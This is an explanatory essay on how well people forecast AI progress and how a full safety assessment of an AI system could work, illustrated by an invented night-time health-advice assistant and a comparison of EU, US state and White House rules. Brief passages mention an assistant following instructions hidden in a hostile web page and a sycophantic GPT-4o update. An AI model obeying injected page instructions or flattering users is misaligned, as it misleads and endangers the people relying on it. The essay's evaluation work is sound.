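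The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Those questions were about costs and large-scale use, while the settled AI questions were about benchmarks and other signs of technical progress. People who underestimate AI's test scores may therefore still overestimate how quickly it changes society, but the settled AI questions don't test this.

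Forecasts over shorter periods have been better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for 2025 was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, the set of security puzzles that SaferAI used in its risk models. Some respondents had judged the benchmark to be hard but had not extended its past trend. Many had expected developers to be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking, so their forecasts reflected what they thought developers would publish as well as what they thought models could do.

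### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute surveys experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, and asks superforecasters and the public the same questions.

At least one of the panel's questions about capability has already been resolved. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of mathematical problems, by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The median forecast therefore has a squared error of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The error is at most 0.04 for the quarter of experts who gave at least 81%, and at least 0.49 for the quarter who gave 30% or less.

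It is unclear whether experts forecast AI better than other people do. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd, who also underestimated progress, suggests that whatever the leaders predict for six months' time will happen in six to 18 months. That rule may not last, because whoever predicts the fastest progress will look the most skilful when progress is unusually fast. Company leaders also have a financial interest in sounding optimistic.

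### Extrapolating a trend

The simplest way to forecast is to assume that a trend will continue. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants failed to beat a formula that did this. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the formula either. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that did not happen, which makes simple formulas look good.

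Scores on a single benchmark are hard to extrapolate because they cannot exceed 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale with no upper limit. Epoch AI estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, choosing the values that best fit all the published scores. It can then compare an old model with a new one even if they were tested on different benchmarks, provided that enough other models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks to link the two.

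The best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*. This was above the trend and five points higher than the previous record of 169, a gain that would have taken about four months at the old pace. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it a week later. Two high scores do not establish a new trend. If the best score in November 2027 is near 188, progress will have returned to the old pace from a higher starting point. A score above 200 would suggest that the pace has increased.

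The trend in *pretraining loss* has also changed recently. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published its models' loss on the company's own code, and METR analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Since early 2026, the loss has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025, although the usual formulas relating loss to computing power would suggest a slowdown. Anyone extending the earlier trend would have expected the improvement now made in one year to take about seven. However, the data come from one company and one kind of text, and loss is an even less direct measure of social effects than a benchmark score is.

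Experts who follow a trend can also be overtaken by it. In April and May 2026, the panel's members predicted how long the software tasks would be that the best model could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Those answers match the trend that METR had published in 2025, in which time horizons doubled about every seven months:

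1.5 hours × 2^(8.4 months ÷ 7 months) = 3.4 hours

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the progress expected over eight months had happened in less than three weeks.

Extrapolation has had successes too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the trend in AI models' Brier scores and projected that the models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported in November that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Because the interval spanned about two years even for a single, well-measured skill, forecasts that give an exact date for something much vaguer deserve caution.

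### Forecasts of harm and social change

The panel also forecasts AI's effects on society. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. It may take decades to learn which group was closest.

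Cybercrime will provide an earlier test. Victims reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. But if losses keep growing at their average rate since 2022, they will reach about $27 billion, between the two forecasts. A result close to $27 billion would be weak evidence about AI's contribution. The total also depends on how many victims report the crime, as with incident reports.

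Events can also come close to fulfilling a prediction without settling it. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. Strict wording makes the question easier to score, but forecasters who correctly expected governments to intervene get no credit yet.

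Another problem arises when a survey asks its members to predict the survey. To make a question about distant scenarios possible to score, the panel's organisers asked members how the panel itself would later judge the pace of AI progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects to treating the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. Suppose a member gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 70% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 20% to see it if it does not:

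expected share of the panel = 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 20% = 25%

This member would answer 25% while believing the chance is 10%. The organisers corrected their description of the question but maintained that the mistake did not affect their main findings.

The panel's members also estimated the risk that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the risk of this happening by 2030 at 0.08% with slow AI progress and 1% with rapid progress, and the risk by 2100 at 2% and 10%. The institute summarises the difference between slow and rapid progress as a fivefold increase in risk, which is correct for 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Nobody has a record of accuracy on such questions. In the 2022 tournament, participants who did well on short-term questions had no consistent view of the long-term risks, so their scores do not show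 whose long-term estimates to believe.

### How informed people disagree

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a small pilot study in which eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that, before 2029, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR defined progress as growth in *effective compute*, which accounts for both computing power and the efficiency of the methods that use it. For example, if a new model uses twice the computing power, and its methods need half as much to get the same result, effective compute has quadrupled.

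| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Progress becomes three times as fast | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms researchers on month-long projects by 2027 | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme social events | above 18% | below 0.5% |

The hypothetical test result nearly eliminated the two groups' disagreement about technical progress, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their minds. An evaluation can change a forecast only if its result is unexpected. Both groups said they would learn little from high scores on a benchmark of day-long research tasks, since many of them already expected such scores.

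Even when experts and superforecasters both assumed that progress had become three or ten times as fast, their forecasts of social events remained far apart. These events included a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use, while superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such a change. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, but this adds little to a very small estimate. If both estimates double, for example, 18% becomes 36% and 0.4% becomes 0.8%.

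A single outcome would not settle the argument. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 0.5% gets a better Brier score than one of 18%, but both forecasters thought it unlikely. METR calls its results suggestive because the groups were tiny and some participants seem to have understood the definition of acceleration differently. The pilot is still good evidence that much of the disagreement about AI's effects on society would remain even with better tests of AI models.

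The same division appeared in public in November 2026. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel instead expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of AI's rapid advance in mathematics. Two weeks later, in the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

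AI could match every expert years before companies automate all work, so these forecasts contradict each other less than they seem to. But the two still differ about how soon AI will surpass people, although both were made with knowledge of the same results in mathematics. The disagreement depends largely on whether those results carry over to other fields. A computer can check a proof, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and learn which ones succeed. Checking whether a hospital has reorganised its wards well takes longer. Forecasters who think most work will become as easy to check as mathematics therefore have reason to expect rapid change everywhere, but those who doubt it can accept all the proofs and still expect a long wait.

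### Scenarios

When forecasts differ this much, planners can prepare for several possible futures without deciding which is most likely. A *scenario* describes one such future in enough detail to test a plan against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses four OECD scenarios for AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so they are not necessarily equally likely.

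Suppose a health ministry plans to test every medicine chatbot once a year:

| AI progress | What happens to the plan |
|---|---|
| Stalls | Each result stays valid for most of the year |
| Slows | Results become outdated towards the end of the year |
| Continues | Patients spend much of the year using models nobody has tested |
| Accelerates | Chatbots start doing things the test does not cover, such as ordering medicines |

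The plan works in the first scenario and fails badly in the last two. If the ministry instead tests every major new version, the plan works in three of the four scenarios and also needs new kinds of test in the fourth. The ministry can learn this without knowing when AGI will arrive.

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts as military planners do. Such planners prepare for an attack that would be disastrous even if they consider it unlikely, without waiting for everyone to agree on the odds. The review also advises governments to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider their plans, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project by itself. In April 2026, soon after the review appeared, METR reported that AI agents could already do some coding tasks of that length. A government that had adopted this trigger would have had to reconsider its plans almost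 immediately.

When precautions are expensive, planners need probabilities as well as scenarios. If the additional tests cost $5 million and would prevent $20 million of harm, but only if progress accelerates, they are worth the money when the probability of acceleration is above 25%. The ministry only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below that threshold, not estimate it exactly. Two experts who put it at 40% and 80% would both conclude that the tests are worthwhile.

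Scenarios also go out of date. Models improved so much during 2026 that a stall at the 2025 level is no longer possible, so planners testing their plans against a stall have to assume more capable models. No set of scenarios is complete, either. Four scenarios that differ only in the pace of progress could all leave out a change in how people use AI.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI may change the outcome it predicts, because developers and governments may act on it. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the medicine chatbot will cause more than 500 poisonings next year. In response, the developer adds an automatic check on every dose, and there are only 50 poisonings. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.64, while a colleague who said 5% gets 0.0025 (lower is better), even though the warning may have prevented many poisonings.

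Forecasters can try to allow for such reactions. Some members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel thought that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and this was one reason for disagreement about the risk. But if forecasters give low estimates because they expect others to act, those others may see the estimates and conclude that they don't need to.

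Predictions can also help make themselves come true. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that employers may stop hiring junior workers because they expect AI to replace those workers soon. Employment would then fall before AI could do the work. Sarma and colleagues add that people with money in AI companies may have an incentive to push prediction markets towards forecasts that benefit them, and that this is easiest on questions about the distant future that few people trade on.

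One remedy is to make *conditional forecasts*. The forecaster could give an 80% chance of more than 500 poisonings if the developer changes nothing, and a 10% chance if it adds the check. These numbers are also more useful to the developer, because they show how much the forecaster expects the check to help. But once the developer has added the check, only the 10% forecast can be scored. Alexander lists conditional questions among the problems AI forecasters have yet to master.

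The developer could score both forecasts by adding the check for a random half of its users, but that would leave the other half exposed to a danger it had reason to take seriously. It can get some of the same information from the check's records. If the check stops thousands of dangerous doses in a year, the warning was probably sound, and if it stops almost none, the forecaster probably exaggerated. For a catastrophe that would happen at most once, there may be no such records, and it can be impossible to tell whether a precaution worked or was unnecessary.

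## What a full safety assessment would contain

A forecast becomes more useful when somebody later checks it, and so does a benchmark score or a trial. A full safety assessment would put the different kinds of evidence in an order that lets later steps test the predictions made in earlier ones:

1. State the decision and whom it affects.
2. Describe the paths to harm and benefit.
3. Test the model.
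4. Study its users.
5. Register predictions, with dates and limits.
6. Release the system in stages.
7. Compare the outcomes with the predictions.
8. Revise the system, the predictions or both.

### An invented health advice assistant

A regional health service wants to offer an AI assistant at night, when clinics are closed. Residents would describe their symptoms, and the assistant would tell them whether to stay at home, see a doctor in the morning or go to hospital at once. Residents can now search the web or ring a nurse, with an average wait of 40 minutes for an answer.

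The decision is whether to offer the assistant to adults in ten of the region's twenty towns for six months. "Is it safe?" would be too broad, because the answer could be different for children or in a country without a nurse line. The decision affects the assistant's users, people who still ring the nurse, patients in the emergency department, and the nurses, who might lose their jobs. The service surveys people who ring at night, partly to find out which languages they need, because nobody will know how well the assistant works in a language that the tests leave out.

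Staff then list the ways the assistant could change what happens to people. The most serious harm would occur if someone having a stroke doesn't mention a numb arm, the assistant advises rest, and the person reaches hospital too late. The assistant could also send too many people with minor complaints to hospital, making everyone there wait longer. The main benefit would be that some people who now wait until morning would go to hospital at once. To check the list, staff review the records of patients who reached hospital late and count how many were delayed for a reason not on the list, such as a lack of transport.

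The model test uses 1,000 written descriptions of emergencies. Evaluators also remove one important symptom from each description and see whether the assistant asks about it. They then run a randomised trial, because people may do much worse with a chatbot than the chatbot does alone, as they did in Bean and colleagues' medical trial. In the new trial, 2,000 volunteers each act out an emergency and a minor complaint. Half use the assistant, and half use whatever they would normally use.

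The service publishes each prediction before it collects the matching data:

| Measurement | Prediction | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Night callers who need a language the tests leave out | 3% | 5% |
| Past late arrivals with a reason not on the list | 10% | 20% |
| Written emergencies the assistant misses | 5% | 8% |
| Trial participants who would stay at home in an emergency | 8% | 2 points above the group without the assistant |
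| Users with an emergency who reach hospital late in the first six months | 12% | 15% |
| Additional needless hospital visits in the first six months | 11 a night | 15 a night |
| Average wait for a nurse in the first six months | 25 minutes | 40 minutes |

If a result exceeds its limit, the service stops and deals with the cause before continuing. If all three results from the first six months of real use are within their limits, the service offers the assistant in all twenty towns.

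In the trial, 120 of the 1,000 people with the assistant would have stayed at home in an emergency, compared with 150 of those without it. The prediction of 8% was too optimistic, but the assistant passed. The 95% interval for the difference runs from almost zero to 6 percentage points in its favour. However, among the 100 people in each group who used a second language, 25 of those with the assistant would have stayed at home, compared with 15 of those without it. These numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, but they are a good reason to offer the assistant only in the main language at first.

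The trial also provides the forecast of needless visits. With a minor complaint, 10% of participants would have gone to hospital with the assistant and 6% without it. The service expects 50,000 conversations in six months, 1,000 of them about emergencies:

additional needless visits = 49,000 × (10% − 6%) = 1,960, or about 11 a night

The service picks the ten towns at random and uses the other ten for comparison, which allows it to detect effects on people who never use the assistant. After six months, 13% of users with an emergency have reached hospital late, and the wait for a nurse has fallen to 22 minutes. But there are 19 additional needless visits a night, so the service does not expand the scheme. The assistant sent people to hospital needlessly about as often as in the trial, but residents had 90,000 conversations instead of 50,000:

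90,000 × 98% × 4% = 3,528, or about 19 a night

The forecast of how many people would use the assistant was wrong, so a model with a higher test score might not solve the problem. The service decides to let the assistant book morning appointments for minor complaints. This could tempt someone with an emergency to wait, so the service repeats the trial with the new version before releasing it more widely.

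Measuring late arrivals raises a privacy problem, because somebody has to link conversations to medical records. The service can ask users for consent and have an independent body link the two and report only totals. People who refuse may differ from those who agree, which makes the figure less reliable. Needless visits are easier to measure, because the service can compare total visits in the two sets of towns without reading any conversations.

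### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A trial result, a list of risks and a nurse's misgivings can't be measured in a common unit. To combine such evidence, engineers of systems such as nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It starts with one main claim, divides it into smaller claims that must all be true for the main claim to hold, and gives the evidence for each.

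For the health assistant, the main claim is that offering it to adults in ten towns for six months is no more dangerous than the present service. This depends on four smaller claims:

- The assistant recognises most emergencies. The evidence is the model test.
- People act on its advice. The evidence is the trial.
- People who do not use it are no worse off. Before release, the evidence is a forecast of waiting times, and the comparison between towns later replaces it.
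- Staff can detect a serious fault and switch the assistant off in time. The evidence is a rehearsal in which managers plant a fault and time the response.

Averaging the results would hide a failure of any one claim. An assistant that scored 95, 90, 95 and 20 out of 100 on the four claims would average 75, the same as one that scored 75 on all of them. If the 20 was for switching the assistant off, a fault could continue for days, and better medical knowledge would not compensate for that. Averaging makes sense only within a claim, for example to combine two trials that measured the same thing.

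*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) also treats safety as several parts rather than a single quantity. It lists five: honest presentation of evidence and uncertainty, control over what the system may do, safe behaviour over time, the organisation's ability to intervene, and the health of the wider supply of information. A change can improve one part and weaken another. For example, if the assistant can look up medical web pages, it may make fewer factual errors, but it could also follow instructions hidden in a hostile page.

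Kasneci and Kasneci use the term *calibration debt* for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. Someone who has received 20 good answers about colds may stop double-checking and then follow a bad answer about chest pain. The health service would have to follow some users for months to detect this. Kasneci and Kasneci offer a framework but do not estimate how common such failures are.

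A safety case can also become paperwork that justifies a decision somebody has already made. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it had missed the main dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. The health service could reduce this risk by paying an outside team to attack its argument and by writing down in advance which findings would refute the argument.

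### Who decides which effects count as harm

Based on the trial's figures, the assistant would get 30 more people out of every 1,000 with an emergency to hospital in time, but it would also cause 1,960 needless visits. That is about 65 needless visits for each additional person who arrives in time. A stroke patient's family may think this is well worth it, while an emergency nurse may worry about the patients who have to wait longer. Measurement can't settle this disagreement, and setting the limit at 15 visits a night already means favoring one view over the other.

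The health service should therefore consult the people affected, including users, hospital staff and people who cannot use a smartphone, before it sets the limits. It should set them before the results are in, so that it cannot choose limits the assistant has already met. Interviews may also reveal effects missing from the list, for example that some older callers ring the nurse mainly for reassurance and would feel abandoned if the line closed.

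Consultation also has limits, because a panel of 20 volunteers doesn't represent a region and its members may never agree on how many needless visits are acceptable to save one life. They don't have to agree, because the service can publish the results for each group separately, and an accountable body such as its board can make the decision and explain it.

People can contribute to such decisions only if they know the rules. The US government's process for reviewing new models under the June 2026 executive order is confidential. In September, a coalition asked President Trump to release the framework and develop it openly, in a letter published by ARI (2026), an American AI policy group. The government could publish the harms it considers and the reasons for its thresholds without giving away the test questions. Publishing every question would help developers and attackers prepare for the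 test.

### What current rules require

The most prominent rules for advanced AI apply to the companies that develop the models. They would mostly not cover a health service that builds an assistant on someone else's model, although other laws, such as those on medical devices, may apply.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to the full procedure. Companies can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the Act's obligations for these models on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

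Before release, a developer that follows the Code has to describe risk scenarios, test the model and estimate the probability and severity of harm. It must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. It also has to look for other large-scale risks, such as those to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes. The developer then gives the EU's AI Office something close to a safety case: a justification for the release and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

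Studies of users remain optional under the European Commission's Code, which lists uplift trials and interviews with members of the public as possible methods but lets developers choose others. After release, a developer must monitor the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". The "and/or" arguably allows it to monitor the model without measuring effects on people. A developer that learns its model led to a death must report it within 10 days, or within 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. These reports provide evidence about the worst outcomes but not about how often they occur.

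The three American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 focus on frontier models and the most serious harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. They have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, where the law takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These laws probably would not address the risk from an assistant that injured people one at a time.

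Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. Neither California nor New York has such a requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as a check of the developer's compliance with the law and of its internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in safety. But the audit does not test whether the company's predictions came true, so a company could pass by following its own framework even if that framework omitted the harm its model went on to cause.

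On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to a voluntary White House accord with four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks it, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

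The accord's text, quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), commits companies to monitor the "capabilities and alignment of their models" during training and deployment. The auditors check whether this monitoring works as intended, so they could approve a company that monitors its models well but doesn't know what happens to its users.

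| Rule | Evidence on users | Evidence on society | Outcomes after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Optional | Developers must look for large-scale risks | Monitoring and reports of serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | Not required | Catastrophic risks only | Reports of critical incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Not required | Catastrophic risks only | Reports of critical incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not required | Catastrophic risks only | Reports of critical incidents |
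| White House accord | Not required | Not required | Monitoring of the model only |

None of these rules requires a developer to publish a prediction about its users and later compare it with what happened. The EU Code comes closest, because a developer that follows it must forecast when its models will reach a higher level of risk and add a safety margin that accounts for the accuracy of similar past assessments. But a developer can't know that accuracy unless it has recorded predictions and outcomes.

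### Access for outside evaluators

A developer may be reluctant to look for problems that would delay its own product, and outsiders cannot look for them without access. The European Commission's Code requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version, its reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not train its models on the evaluators' test questions without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

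According to Kris Yotam's wiki, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers also need outside evaluators when they assess a model before release, unless they show that the model is similarly safe to one that already complies or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. If qualified evaluators remain scarce, the second exemption could apply often.

Illinois will require developers to give auditors all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Developers must also summarise how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Readers will then at least be able to see when a company assessed those risks without outside evaluators.

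Companies have good reasons to be careful about what they share with evaluators. Criminals would most want to steal a version of the model without safeguards, and user conversations contain private information. Evaluators can reduce the risk of theft by testing the model on the company's premises or on hardware the company supplies, both of which the EU Code allows.

The second problem is harder to solve, and the rules hardly address it. An evaluator with full access to a model can measure its knowledge of strokes but not how often real users omit a symptom. To learn this, the evaluator could write the analysis and have the company run it on its own servers and share only the totals. The evaluator would still have to check that the company had not left out inconvenient data, perhaps by planting artificial conversations and confirming that the totals include them.

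### Cost and the pace of releases

The effort put into an assessment should depend on how many people a system reaches and how badly it could hurt them. A trial with people can cost millions of dollars. If the assessment of the health assistant cost $2 million, that would be $1 per adult in a region with two million adults. The same assessment would cost a two-person company with 5,000 users $400 per user. The EU Code similarly asks for scrutiny in proportion to the risk and lets small companies file less detailed reports.

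Small companies could also share parts of an assessment. A list of paths to harm, a set of written emergency cases and a trial design are useful for assessing any health assistant. The trial's results are harder to reuse, because another assistant may ask different questions or attract different users.

Time is a bigger obstacle than cost when a supplier replaces its model every two months and an assessment takes a year. The survey of callers, the list of paths and the results for people without the assistant remain valid after the model is replaced, until those people or their circumstances change. The health service could rerun the model test on every version and repeat the trial only when the test results or the assistant's behaviour change by more than an agreed amount. It could also require the supplier to keep the tested version running until the new one has passed.

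The European Commission's Code allows a shortcut of this kind. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe" if the model scores no higher than an assessed model on relevant benchmarks, and if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm and knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. Lower scores are safer here because these benchmarks measure dangerous abilities. But a model's behaviour can get worse while its benchmark scores stay nearly the same, as Ibrahim and colleagues showed with their warmer models, and a developer may not know this unless it has tested for it. The shortcut would be safer if it also required a small test of the new model's behaviour in realistic conversations.

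### Proposed remedies

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion article on the OECD's website, makes five recommendations. Evaluators should balance standard tests with tests for particular languages and uses, and test throughout a system's life. Governments and companies should train qualified examiners and find ways to explain results to the people affected. Model developers and the companies that use their models should each run tests suited to their role. Governments, companies, universities and civil society should all help design the evaluations.

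The article argues that standard tests accepted in several countries would reduce costs and make it easier for new companies to compete. This is plausible for model tests, but each test made for a particular language or group, as in the first recommendation, adds to the cost. Dividing the work between developers and their customers would help the health service, which could rely on the developer's tests for dangerous abilities and spend its own money on patients. But the roadmap doesn't specify which results should stop a release or who should pay for the evaluations.

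Another remedy is to make errors easier to catch, so that safety depends less on predicting them. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that AI systems perform only low-risk actions by themselves, get a person's confirmation for medium-risk actions, and get an independent check for high-risk ones. The health assistant could answer questions about colds by itself, ask users to confirm an appointment, and have a nurse review the case before advising anyone with chest pain to stay at home.

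Human checks can fail too. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that reviewers may not provide real oversight if they lack time, evidence or authority. The health service can test its reviewers by planting bad advice among the cases that nurses review. If the nurses catch 19 of 20 errors on a quiet evening but only 11 of 20 on a busy one, the service needs more nurses or fewer referrals, whatever the model's score.

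### The case for a smaller assessment

Some harms are so severe that an assessor might reasonably ignore everything else. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and studying needless hospital visits leaves them less time to study biological weapons. A health service can correct bad advice after the first complaints, but nobody can undo a pandemic. People also disagree much less about whether a pandemic is a harm. A government can enforce clear thresholds for a short list of grave risks, while requiring assessors to consider every effect on society could produce long reports that nobody reads.

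These are strong arguments for giving the gravest risks priority before release, but weaker ones for assessing nothing else. Even rare injuries can affect many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users. The short list of risks may also be incomplete, as OpenAI's was when it released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

A narrow assessment also gives a developer little chance to learn how accurate its predictions are. A poor record of predicting ordinary harms would be a reason to distrust the developer's estimates of catastrophic risk, though a good record would not prove them right.

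A reasonable compromise would be to require every developer of a frontier model to assess the most serious risks before release, and to require the full procedure only for systems that many people use or that affect important decisions about health, money or rights. These systems should include general chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, even those not sold as medical products, because people ask them for medical advice.
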